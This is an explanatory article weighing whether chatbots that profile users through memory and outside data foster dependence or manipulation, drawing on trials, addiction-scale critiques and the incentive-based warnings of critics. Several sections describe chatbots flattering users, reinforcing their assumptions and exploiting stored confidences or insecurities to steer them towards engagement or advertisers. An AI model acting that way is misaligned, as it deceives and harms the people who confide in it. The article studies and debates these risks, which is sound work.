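# Whether long-term use of chatbots that profile their users is addictive or manipulative

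## What a chatbot can know about its user, and what is in dispute

Chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Four of the best known (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI) adjust their answers to the user and can now carry information about them from one conversation to the next. Researchers call this adjustment personalisation. Part of its appeal is that a vegetarian who mentions their diet once gets recipes without meat from then on.

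Critics worry that, over months or years, a chatbot with a detailed profile of its user might become hard to give up and better at changing the user's mind. Some therefore call such chatbots addictive and manipulative. Addiction is a disorder marked by impaired control, rising priority over other activities and continued use despite harm. Dependence is a broader term for attachment or reliance that makes stopping hard, whether or not a clinician would diagnose a disorder. Manipulation is influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person, though philosophers and lawyers disagree about what makes it wrongful.

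Using a chatbot at all may change people, so evidence of that effect has to be kept separate from evidence of what the chatbot's information about them adds.

### Why a fixed model can adapt to a person

Each chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on enormous quantities of text. The weights normally don't change in response to what users type while they chat.

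The context, which is the text the model receives as input before each answer, does change. It contains the company's standing instructions (the system prompt, which users rarely see), the conversation so far, and anything else the company's software inserts. If the context includes the line "the user is a nurse who works nights", the same weights will produce different advice about sleep. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes personalisation as a shift from generic to tailored output that happens when details about a user that were not in the training data become available to the model or it can infer them.

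Their experiment shows that profiling a user can be simple. For one group of participants, the researchers updated a summary of earlier conversations at the end of each day and put it in the next day's system prompt. For another group, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned each participant's answers to a long questionnaire into a written description. For example, it described a high score on a psychological scale called "need for cognition" as "likes mental challenges". Such text, which software stores and then adds to the chatbot's input, is a user profile. It differs from a user model, which is the language model's internal representation of the person, inferred from the conversation.

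Developers also shape a model for users in general, before any particular person uses it. In preference training, people compare or score answers, and the developer usually trains a second model to predict their ratings, since it can score far more answers than people could read. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies also collect related judgements from live use. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether Gemini's answers were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which help the company improve its models. Training changes the model for every user, so if raters like being agreed with, the model may tend towards sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy), even with a user it has no information about.

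### Three sources of knowledge about a user

A chatbot can infer things about its user within one conversation without storing anything. It can guess at age, education or mood from vocabulary, spelling, the topic and facts the user mentions in passing. Switching off a memory feature does not prevent this, because the model has to process a message to answer it.

**Memory** is a feature that saves facts or summaries from past chats and feeds them into later ones. Some products keep a list of facts, some keep updating a general summary, and some search old conversations when a question seems to require it. The profile grows with use, so it contains much more about someone who has chatted for a year than about a new user.

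**Outside data** comes from sources other than the chat, such as email, photos, search history and shopping, so the chatbot can draw on things the user never told it. Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) describes the clearest case. Meta already used information from other businesses, such as what people bought or which games they played, to choose advertisements. In June 2026 it announced that the same information would shape its AI's responses. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) reports that the change had begun by 30 July.

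### What the four products store

The companies describe their current practice in help pages and notices, mainly OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's privacy notice, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Meta's page on remembered details. A 2025 report by the technology site BGR describes ChatGPT's default setting, and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes Gemini's.

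| Product | What can feed the profile | Default | What users can see or delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, the user's own instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | On in most countries, off in the EU (as of 2025) | A summary open to correction, saved memories, and some of the sources behind an answer |
| Gemini | Past chats, the user's own instructions, connected Google apps | Past chats on; Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube only if the user opts in | Past chats and, for eligible users, an editable summary |
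| Claude | Topics saved during chats and during tasks that run in the cloud | On for personal plans, off for Team and Enterprise plans | Every saved topic, to read, edit or delete |
| Meta AI | Details from chats, age, gender, location, activity on Meta's apps and on other businesses' sites | Saves some details unasked, others only on request | A list of saved details, plus a setting for data from other businesses |

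Much of this is recent. In January 2026, Google let users in the United States link Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and choose which apps to connect (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). It has since extended the feature to most of the world, but still excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria (Google, *Personal Intelligence*). Memory of past Gemini chats began reaching free users outside Europe in February (9to5Google, 2026). In June, OpenAI introduced a system that revises ChatGPT's memories over time. Paying subscribers in the United States got it first, and free users were due to get it within weeks (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). In October, Meta introduced models with what it calls active memory, which keep useful information from earlier conversations (El Khyat,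 2026, *Meta's new AI wants to remember everything you tell it*).

The products handle sensitive information differently, which matters to anyone worried about exploitation. Claude does not save topics such as health, religious belief, politics or gender identity unless the user turns that on, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists criminal history and immigration status among the things it never saves. Google states that Gemini, with Memory on, may use sensitive information from a person's chats. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) lists health and where the user lives among the details that can appear in Gemini's summary. OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in ChatGPT's memory if users share it.

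Users can see more of what a chatbot holds about them than they could a year ago. Google's editable summary, introduced in November 2026, sorts what Gemini holds into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. It is officially limited to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working on a free account abroad. However, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's version may omit details, and that the sources displayed under an answer may not show every factor that shaped the answer.

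Removing a fact from a chatbot's memory can take more than one step. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact but does not delete the original, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Claude also keeps memory entries after the user deletes the conversation they came from, though the user can remove each entry separately. Google says that to clear a fact Gemini found in a connected app, a user must both delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app, because either one alone can supply the fact again. Meta says Meta AI may still refer to a deleted detail if it came up in a recent chat. Switching off Meta's setting for data from other businesses stops Meta from using that data for personalisation but does not stop those businesses from sending it, according to Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to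 personalize AI responses*.

ChatGPT and Gemini offer temporary chats, and Claude offers incognito chats. These chats add nothing to memory. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still draw on existing memories unless the user picks the unpersonalised option at the start.

A company may keep a person's chats to personalise that person's answers, to improve its models for everyone, or both. Google long tied the two uses together in one setting. Bonggolto (2026) reported in *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline* that in November 2026 Google began letting people save their Gemini history without contributing it to training. A person who opts out of training may therefore still have a profile.

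### How researchers measure an effect

Surveys of existing users can mislead. If lonely people are more likely to choose a chatbot with memory, its users will be lonelier on average than other users, even if the memory has no effect on loneliness. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups by chance. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the treatment.

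Akbulut and colleagues ran such a trial with 992 people, who discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier sessions, another's had the questionnaire portrait, and the control group's kept nothing between sessions. Any difference between the control group and the others is an effect of the profile. A change shared by all three groups suggests an effect of repeated use, but it could also reflect something else about those five days, because the study had no group without a chatbot.

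Questionnaire scores have arbitrary units, so researchers often restate differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If scores for feeling close to a chatbot average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, a rise of 3 points is 0.3 standard deviations. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a person from the middle of the group to roughly the 62nd percentile. Akbulut and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of this size. A trial of that kind can easily miss a real effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which might still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

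Studies of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone follows a piece of advice, often report an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of one group follow the advice, their odds are 20/80, or 0.25. If 30% of another group do, their odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. The odds ratio is 0.43 divided by 0.25, or about 1.7, where a ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. But people in the second group are only 1.5 times as likely to follow the advice, and the gap between the two figures widens as the outcome becomes more common.

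### Four questions inside one

The charge that profiling makes chatbots addictive and manipulative runs together several claims that need separate evidence:

1. Does the chatbot adapt to the user?
2. Does adaptation increase use?
3. Does use become dependence?
4. Does adaptation increase persuasion?

A model that stores facts about a person may not use them well. In *Know Me, Respond to Me*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025) built more than 180 simulated chat histories, each up to 60 sessions long, and asked models to pick the reply that best fitted the user's current situation. The leading models then, such as GPT-4.5, were right only about half the time, though those models are now old.

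Successful adaptation also does not have to mean more use. Someone who no longer has to explain the background may finish sooner. In a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, access to earlier chats had no detectable effect on how appealing people found the chatbot, although it made them more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. Appeal ratings do not measure time spent, so this result does not settle whether such access increases use.

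People can use a chatbot heavily without depending on it. A translator may keep one open all day and forget about it at the weekend, while someone who talks to one for twenty minutes each night may find it very hard to stop. Even when dependence develops, the profile may not be the cause. In the DeepMind trial, repeated contact contributed more to feelings of closeness than personalisation did, although the personalised groups differed from the control group in how they sought advice and shared information.

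A single conversation can change a person's mind, so persuasion doesn't require habitual use. Researchers disagree about whether a profile of the user makes a chatbot more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) on political issues, in which tailoring had a small effect compared with factors such as model size and further training. They also cite Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones. Even clear evidence that profiles help would not prove manipulation, because a doctor who fits an explanation to a frightened patient also uses knowledge of that patient to persuade.

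There are three positions on these questions. Critics of profiling argue that a chatbot that has spent months learning someone's needs and weak points will foster dependence and gain an unfair power to persuade. Sceptics argue that the evidence is too thin or too mixed to call these chatbots "addictive" or "manipulative", and that ordinary helpfulness explains much of what worries the critics. Others think the danger comes from the goals of training, and argue that a chatbot trained to please people or keep them talking will do harm with or without a profile.

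## The case that profile-based chatbots are addictive and manipulative

Critics of profiling start from how much people confide in a chatbot and ask what a company could do with it. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People tell a chatbot more about themselves than they tell a search engine or a social media feed.
2. The chatbot can fit each sentence to one person.
3. The company gains when people use the chatbot longer or more often.
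4. The user cannot see the adaptation.
5. So people will use the chatbot more than they would choose to, and its influence on them will escape their notice.

Critics support the first premise by pointing to how much conversation reveals. Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at the University of Cambridge, says in a university statement that what people say in conversation, how they say it and what software can infer from it are "far more intimate than just records of online interactions". *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) argues that companies no longer need tracking cookies to build a profile, because ordinary questions reveal enough. Its examples also show that the guesses can be crude. A model may infer that someone asking about software development is male, or that a fluent English speaker in Nigeria is in the United States.

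The second premise covers both facts about the user and any record a company might keep of how the user reacted to earlier attempts at persuasion. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) argues that an AI agent with such a record could change tactics mid-conversation.

Some developers state the third premise openly. Artem Rodichev, founder of the companion-chatbot company Ex-Human, said that conversational AI should "prioritise emotional engagement" and that users spent longer with his chatbots than on Instagram, YouTube or TikTok, according to The Star's *AI chatbots want you hooked* (2025). *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that its developers optimised for "social engagement".

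The fourth premise has weakened as companies have added summaries that users can read and edit. But users cannot tell from a list of stored facts why they got one wording rather than another. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that a user sees the conversation but may see neither the stored profile nor the objective that guides the adaptation.

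Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. A private therapist who charges by the hour also hears secrets, chooses words to suit the client and earns more from longer treatment, yet few people conclude that therapy is manipulative. The critics also need to claim that the company's interests conflict with the user's and that nothing like a therapist's professional duties restrains the company.

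### How personal replies could produce dependence

Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, give a psychological account of how use becomes dependence. They begin with "self-specificity", a term from psychiatry and neuroscience for what ties an experience to a person's sense of self. People tend to respond more strongly to rewards that feel personal, and ChatGPT can supply these in several ways, with each good experience giving the user a reason to come back. ChatGPT answers every question respectfully, however private or trivial. It refers back to earlier questions and preferences, so the user feels known. It also helps people finish tasks, which makes them feel competent.

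The paper also says that users may form a "pseudosocial" bond with ChatGPT, which imitates a friendship but is one-sided. Social exchange theory holds that people keep up relationships whose rewards exceed their costs. ChatGPT offers comfort and attention for very little effort, and it is more predictable than a friend. Someone who comes to prefer it may see less of other people and rely on the chatbot more as a result.

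Validation could strengthen the habit. In one of their examples, a person who believes that remote work lowers productivity asks ChatGPT why it does. The answer lists problems with remote work, the person asks a follow-up question that makes the same assumption, and the next answer supports the belief again. The person gets used to going to ChatGPT for confirmation and misses the objections a colleague might have raised.

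Constant availability matters most in the authors' discussion of work. Quick answers may make people less willing to wait, and a chatbot that is always available lets compulsive workers carry on into the night. These workers may feel anxious or frustrated without it, which the authors compare to withdrawal. The authors also expect people who let a chatbot make more and more of their decisions to lose confidence in their own judgement.

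Much of this would happen without a user profile. ChatGPT is available at three in the morning even to a first-time user, and the remote-work loop requires only that the model accept the assumption in the question. Even the example given of ChatGPT's memory, a query about teachers' salaries in Hong Kong followed by a request for the figure in US dollars, uses only the current conversation. A stored profile adds familiarity that lasts from one conversation to the next.

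*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots, warns that a chatbot's memory of personal details and shared history can deepen emotional bonds. It tells designers not to use memory to create dependency, and recommends that users control what the chatbot remembers, since they differ in what they want it to keep.

Yankouskaya and colleagues use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependent behaviour, without applying diagnostic criteria, and say that relying on ChatGPT for company does not inherently lead to addiction. They list whether personalisation amplifies addictive tendencies as a question for future research, and suggest looking especially at perfectionists and at people who fear uncertainty or need control. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of people who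 describe themselves as addicted, also gives a large role to the chatbot's agreeableness.

### The intention economy

The charge of manipulation depends on companies having a motive to steer their users. Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, a historian of technology at Cambridge, offered one in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024). Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy?* (2025) reproduces the main passages.

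Since the 1990s, they argue, internet companies have sold people's limited attention. Advertisers can bid for space on a page as someone opens it, or book a billboard for next month. In an intention economy, companies would also sell signs of what a person plans or wants. A language model would draw out those signs in conversation, and software would record and classify them. Businesses would then bid for the chance to influence what the person does next. In their example, a chatbot recalls that the user felt overworked and offers to book the cinema ticket they had discussed.

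In such a market, the profile would help predict what the person might want. It would also help the model choose its words, which could match the person's vocabulary, politics, age and taste for flattery. Chaudhary and Penn think the same methods could influence which hotel or political candidate a person chooses.

They also say that the intention economy was "more aspiration than reality" when they wrote. The early signs they cite are suggestive at best. In 2023 OpenAI asked for data that expresses human intention, and in 2024 Apple gave app developers a way to predict what a user might do next. Neither is a market in intentions, and an assistant has to work out what people intend to help them.

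Conversable Economist doubts that the idea is fundamentally new, noting that Vance Packard's 1957 book *The Hidden Persuaders* described how businesses and politicians manipulate desires. Chaudhary and Penn answer that a chatbot could intervene earlier, before a person has made up their mind. The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* adds that chatbots with persistent memory can track how a person's curiosity develops, as well as what they like.

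### Hitzig's warning about ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig gave the strongest recent restatement of this case in a New York Times essay explaining why she resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT (SiliconANGLE, 2026). She had spent two years there helping to shape how it built and priced its models. DT Next reprinted the essay as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

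Hitzig writes that ChatGPT's users have created an "archive of human candor that has no precedent", partly because they believed they were talking to something with no hidden agenda. They told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. She fears that advertising built on this archive could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent, though she does not object to advertising in itself.

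OpenAI says that it labels advertisements, keeps them from influencing answers and does not optimise for engagement solely to earn more advertising revenue. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* also quotes the company's promise to keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig expects the first advertisements to follow these rules and later ones to break them, because the company will have a financial incentive to break them. She cites Facebook as a precedent. It promised users control of their data and a vote on policy changes, then gradually abandoned both promises under pressure from its advertising model.

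This supplies the conflict of interest that the four premises lack. But it is a forecast about incentives, and Hitzig reports no case of ChatGPT using someone's confidences against them. Her argument about dependence is weaker than her argument about advertising. She cites reports that OpenAI already tries to increase daily users, "likely" by making the model more flattering, but that kind of flattery does not require a profile.

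### What carries over from social media

Hitzig compares what companies do with their promises, whereas Li and colleagues compare the products themselves. They describe a loop in which a service observes a person, infers something, adapts what it presents and observes the response.

| Step | Social media feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Clicks, follows, reactions, time spent on a post | Requests, corrections, confidences, return visits |
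| Infer | What the person likes or will engage with | The person's goals, beliefs and circumstances |
| Adapt | Choose and rank existing posts | Write explanations, questions and advice to suit the person |
| Influence | Exposure to posts, approval from others | Reassurance, recommendations, replies to objections |
| Update | Revise the ranking | Add to the context or memory |

Two lessons from feeds apply fairly directly to chatbots. First, harm can arise without anyone intending it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) explains that software built to maximise engagement will promote outrage or envy if either keeps people's attention. Second, repeated use does not prove a settled preference. What people see can change what they want to see next, so an app may partly create the demand it appears to satisfy. Critics therefore do not accept repeated use as evidence that a chatbot is good for its users.

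Chatbots also differ from feeds in ways that Li and colleagues think could strengthen the feedback loop. A chatbot can write a new answer to the objection a person has just made, while a feed can only choose among existing posts. Users may also tell a chatbot exactly why a suggestion hurt, which is more detailed than a feed's record that someone skipped a video. The same chatbot may help with work, shopping and a marriage, and apply what it infers in one area to another. Researchers can inspect public posts, but usually only the user and the company can see a private chat.

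Li and colleagues illustrate how these features could combine. Someone keeps telling a chatbot about a conflict with a friend or relative. Agreeable answers encourage the person to return and say more, and over many conversations the details together show the person's insecurities. If the system then used those insecurities to push the person towards a hidden goal, that would be manipulation. They call this a possible mechanism to test and say existing studies do not establish the whole sequence.

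The host of a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, says the race for attention has become a race for "our affection and even our intimacy". Zak Stein, who founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, calls this the "attachment economy". "Attention is about where you focus. Attachment is about who you are," he says in an interview quoted in TechRadar's *I looked into how AI chatbots respond to emotions*. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, draws a related distinction between older "dark patterns" (designs that trick or pressure users), which exploit biases in people's thinking, and what it calls relationship-based deceptive patterns, which exploit the bond with the chatbot.

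Unlike an endless feed, which supplies the next post unasked, a chatbot normally waits for the user to write something, which gives the user a chance to stop. Yankouskaya and colleagues leave open whether active conversation creates a stronger dependency than passive scrolling.

### Who holds the position

Supporters of this view differ in how much they claim. Yankouskaya and colleagues mainly call for research, and Chaudhary and Penn warn of a market that did not yet exist when they wrote. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) is more accusatory, arguing that human-like design serves companies by making people more dependent on online services, and that users who feel a social bond with a chatbot are less likely to notice the corporation behind it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots, holds that the risk of manipulation is greatest in long-term use, as personalised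 influence accumulates, and that manipulation can arise without a designer intending it.

*Affective AI Safety* (2026) also raises the concern of slow, unnoticed harm, but attributes the harm to training that rewards engagement and agreement. This places the paper closer to those who blame the goals of training than to those who blame the profile.

Among advocates, the Center for Humane Technology and Hitzig make this case most clearly. The European Commission has not gone as far. In autumn 2026 it proposed two laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, that use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, call this a first for EU legislation. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, said the Digital Fairness Act would give consumers "more choice and control". The Brussels Times' *European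 Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that users could switch off features such as endless scrolling. It lists social media, video platforms, shops and games among the services covered, but does not mention chatbots. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say more study is needed of how well the act would protect people who deal with AI agents. The Commission has therefore accepted that a design can be addictive, but has not found that profiling makes chatbots addictive. Some American states have made stronger accusations in lawsuits against chatbot companies.

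### What the position predicts

People on all sides could agree that some users spend too long with chatbots, but critics of profiling claim more specifically that the profile makes the problem worse. If a trial gave only one group's chatbot a profile of each user, these critics should expect that group to use the chatbot more, find it harder to give up and change their minds more often in the direction it argues for. Those who blame training would expect most of the harm to appear in both groups, and sceptics would expect the profile to make little difference or to help.

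If the proposed mechanisms are right, the gap between the groups should also widen over months as the profiles fill up. It should shrink if researchers secretly replace each profile with that of a similar stranger, because the critics attribute the effect to accurate knowledge of the individual. If the gap survived the swap, the cause would be users' impression that the chatbot knows them. Showing people how their profile shaped an answer should also weaken the answer's influence, if concealment matters as much as the fourth premise implies.

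To confirm the position, researchers would have to test whether people use these chatbots more than they would choose to, either by comparing how long people meant to spend with how long they actually spent, or by asking whether they later regretted it. Longer use alone would not be enough, since people also use a good tool more.

If a trial found no effect, critics could reply that their argument assumes a company with something to gain, while a research chatbot may have nothing to sell. A profile could therefore be harmless in the trial but dangerous in a commercial product. But this reply makes the company's aims part of the cause, so critics would also have to show that a company with the same aims would do less harm without profiles.

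## The case that the two labels are wrong or premature

Sceptics can accept the critics' account of how much a chatbot learns about its user and still object to both labels. They argue that calling chatbots addictive is a medical claim without the evidence doctors would require, and that calling them manipulative condemns adapting to what one knows about a person, which good teachers do every day. Some sceptics think the labels are wrong, while others think they are premature and that better studies could one day justify them.

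### Questionnaires borrowed from other addictions

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) give the main statement of the medical objection in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. They found at least four questionnaires presented as measures of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Ciudad-Fernández likened this to "diagnosing dance addiction using the same criteria as heroin", according to the Romanian newspaper Bursa's *Study: AI chatbots are not addictive* (2025).

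To build such a questionnaire, a researcher takes a list of drug addiction symptoms, replaces the drug with "ChatGPT", asks people how far they agree with each statement and adds up the answers. The symptoms usually include salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more of it for the same effect) and withdrawal (the person feels bad without it). *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (2025) explains that researchers in the field call this reuse of criteria the "confirmatory approach".

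The borrowing often happens in several steps. *Impairments of Sociocognitive Functions in Individuals with Behavioral Addictions* (2023) notes that a common questionnaire for internet addiction adapts the criteria for gambling. One of the ChatGPT scales follows proposed criteria for gaming. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found scales adapted from work on social media, smartphones and computers. One of the studies took seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

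When a questionnaire statement is adapted to refer to ChatGPT, agreeing with it may not mean what agreeing with the original did. One study in the review asked people whether they "always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", and Dagnino and colleagues point out that people who agree may simply find it useful. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes another scale, which asks whether people would feel "anxious or uncomfortable" if they could not use AI chatbots. A programmer with a deadline that afternoon would probably say yes because they need the chatbot for work, just as they need electricity. In interviews for *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* (2024), a participant who had ChatGPT write emails every day said, "I don't know what I would do without it."

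A keen user with nothing wrong can therefore get a high score. Vasiliu adds that the method risks circularity, because if every question describes a symptom of addiction, people with high scores will look addicted whatever the reason for their answers.

Some researchers who worry about dependence accept much of this. Rizvi, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2025), two of whom earlier argued that ChatGPT could foster dependence, call the reliance on classic addiction symptoms a conceptual limitation. Montag, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically*, prefer the term "over-reliance" and ask how constantly handing mental tasks to machines affects people's thinking.

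But a flawed questionnaire doesn't show that its high scorers are well, either. Agreement with a statement such as "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" is also hard to explain as enthusiasm. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, tried to build a better scale. They drew on interviews as well as older questionnaires, tested their questions on 1,508 people in China and the United States, and checked a nine-question version on another 1,426. They did not assume that a high score meant addiction, and they agree with the sceptics that heavy use of a chatbot as a tool is not enough to count as one. They think emotional reliance may carry more risk. However, their scale still follows the criteria for gaming disorder, so the criticism that such scales borrow their criteria still partly applies.

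### The missing evidence of harm

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues say that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, meaning trouble with ordinary life such as work, study or relationships. They concluded that research on ChatGPT and similar chatbots had not produced this evidence. Their criteria do not include hours of use, because someone can spend all day with a chatbot and still have a good job, close friends and no wish to stop.

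*Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* (2020) gives an even stricter definition of behavioural addiction. It excludes behaviour that another disorder explains, that the person freely chooses, that takes up a lot of time without causing distress or impairment, or that is a way of coping.

The exclusion for coping matters most for companion chatbots. If people turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or depressed, heavy use may be a result of those problems rather than their cause. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. On this view, a depressed teenager who talks to a chatbot all evening needs help with depression, and a diagnosis of chatbot addiction could lead to the wrong treatment. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues fear such unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation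 of useful tools, and Bursa reports that they also worry about stigma.

Sceptics can explain apparent withdrawal in a similar way, since people also grieve when a favourite café closes. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (2026) says distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly ends a service that people relied on for support, and treats it partly as a matter of consumer protection.

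The coping exclusion is open to challenge, though. Someone who starts drinking to get through a bereavement can become dependent on alcohol, and the drinking is then a problem of its own. A definition that excluded every case that began as coping would miss such people.

The critics' best reply is that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that there is none. Researchers had had little time to look for harm when Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues wrote. Dagnino and colleagues found only 16 suitable studies from 2023 and 2024 combined. Most of the research in their review relied on one-time surveys, which could not show whether a problem lasted or what had caused it.

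*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* challenges the sceptics with an analysis of 334 Reddit entries, 197 of which described symptoms. The most common was salience, which is weak evidence if the paper on social media is right that salience does not indicate a problem. But 63 entries described conflict with other parts of life, and some users kept deleting an app and reinstalling it. These are the kinds of harm and lost control the sceptics asked to see. However, no clinician examined the users. The researchers also selected people who already considered themselves addicted, so the entries cannot show how common such cases are.

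A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) points out that many people use drugs without becoming addicted, but drugs destroy other users' lives. If chatbots were similar, a study of average users could find nothing wrong and still miss the few people in trouble.

### How the dispute over gaming turned out

Sceptics also appeal to history. Montag and colleagues cite the psychologist Amy Orben, who has described how societies respond to new technologies, from books to smartphones, with moral panic, meaning alarm out of proportion to the danger. Researchers have also proposed dozens of "new" behavioural addictions, and *Transdiagnostic or Disorder Specific?* (2020) reports the criticism that this treats daily life as illness and makes the field less credible.

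One of the longest of these disputes was over gaming. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association introduced Internet Gaming Disorder as a provisional diagnosis. It listed nine symptoms, including preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal, and required at least five within a year. Opponents said it risked classifying a hobby as an illness. The World Health Organization then held a four-year consultation and adopted its own diagnosis, gaming disorder, in 2019. *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* (2019) gives the criteria, which are the usual marks of addiction (losing control, giving gaming increasing priority and continuing to play despite harm) over at least 12 months. Many psychologists and psychiatrists welcomed the decision, but the games industry and some academics objected.

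The WHO adopted a gaming diagnosis despite opposition, although the American psychiatric manual still lists the condition as one for further study. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, report that researchers still debate whether the diagnoses are valid and apply across cultures. Supporters reply, according to *Diagnostic and Classification Considerations Regarding Gaming Disorder* (2019), that a defined disorder need not affect most players and gives doctors a framework for helping those who are harmed.

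The sceptics got part of what they wanted. The WHO's core criteria include neither tolerance nor withdrawal, and no number of hours is enough for a diagnosis. "Internet addiction", a much broader idea, still has no agreed criteria. Sceptics can also point to a five-year study, cited in *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (2026), which found that several excessive behaviours were often temporary.

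If chatbots follow the same course, "chatbot addiction" may prove too broad a label, since it would cover using them for homework, fantasy stories and romance. A narrower diagnosis that strictly requires lasting harm could still be accepted. "Premature" is also a safer claim for a sceptic than "wrong", because someone who said in 2013 that the evidence on gaming was too thin could have been right and still seen an official diagnosis six years later.

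### When adapting to someone is ordinary help

Sceptics argue that to call a chatbot manipulative, critics need to show something like deceit or a hidden aim, as well as personal knowledge and successful influence. A teacher who notices that a pupil panics at algebra might begin with a puzzle about football scores, introduce the letters later and praise the pupil just before the hard part. She is using what she knows about a weakness to change what the pupil believes and does, but few people would call this manipulation. If personal knowledge and successful influence were enough, most good teaching would be manipulative.

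Critics can accept the comparison with a teacher as a defense of adaptation as a technique and still fear the company's hidden aim. A teacher wants her pupil to manage without her eventually, but a company that gains from longer chats may not want that for its users.

Sceptics also argue that profiling users adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. If the small effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found is typical, the main concern about persuasive chatbots should be how well they argue with any user. Matz and colleagues got a contrary result, so the question remains open, and neither study shows what effect months of accumulated knowledge about a user might have. Even a weak effect would not show that chatbots aren't manipulative, because a con artist who fools no one has still tried to manipulate people.

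Sceptics also stress that users are free to ignore a suggestion, tell the chatbot it is wrong, ask it to argue the other side, or switch to a competitor. Many can also delete what it has stored about them. But people can resist an influence only if they notice it, and a chatbot with a year of someone's history is harder to replace than a new one. The argument also assumes that users are not addicted, so it fails for any who find it very hard to stop.

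The same knowledge can do people good. Vasiliu lists personalised teaching, help at any hour and practice spaced out over time among the benefits of ChatGPT for learning. In psychiatry, AI tools may follow a patient's progress, offer support when it is needed and help people keep to their treatment. Memory might also help a chatbot detect distress earlier. If someone who had sent months of cheerful messages about friends began writing at four in the morning about feeling worthless, a chatbot that remembered the earlier messages could detect the change, while one without memory would have only that night's messages.

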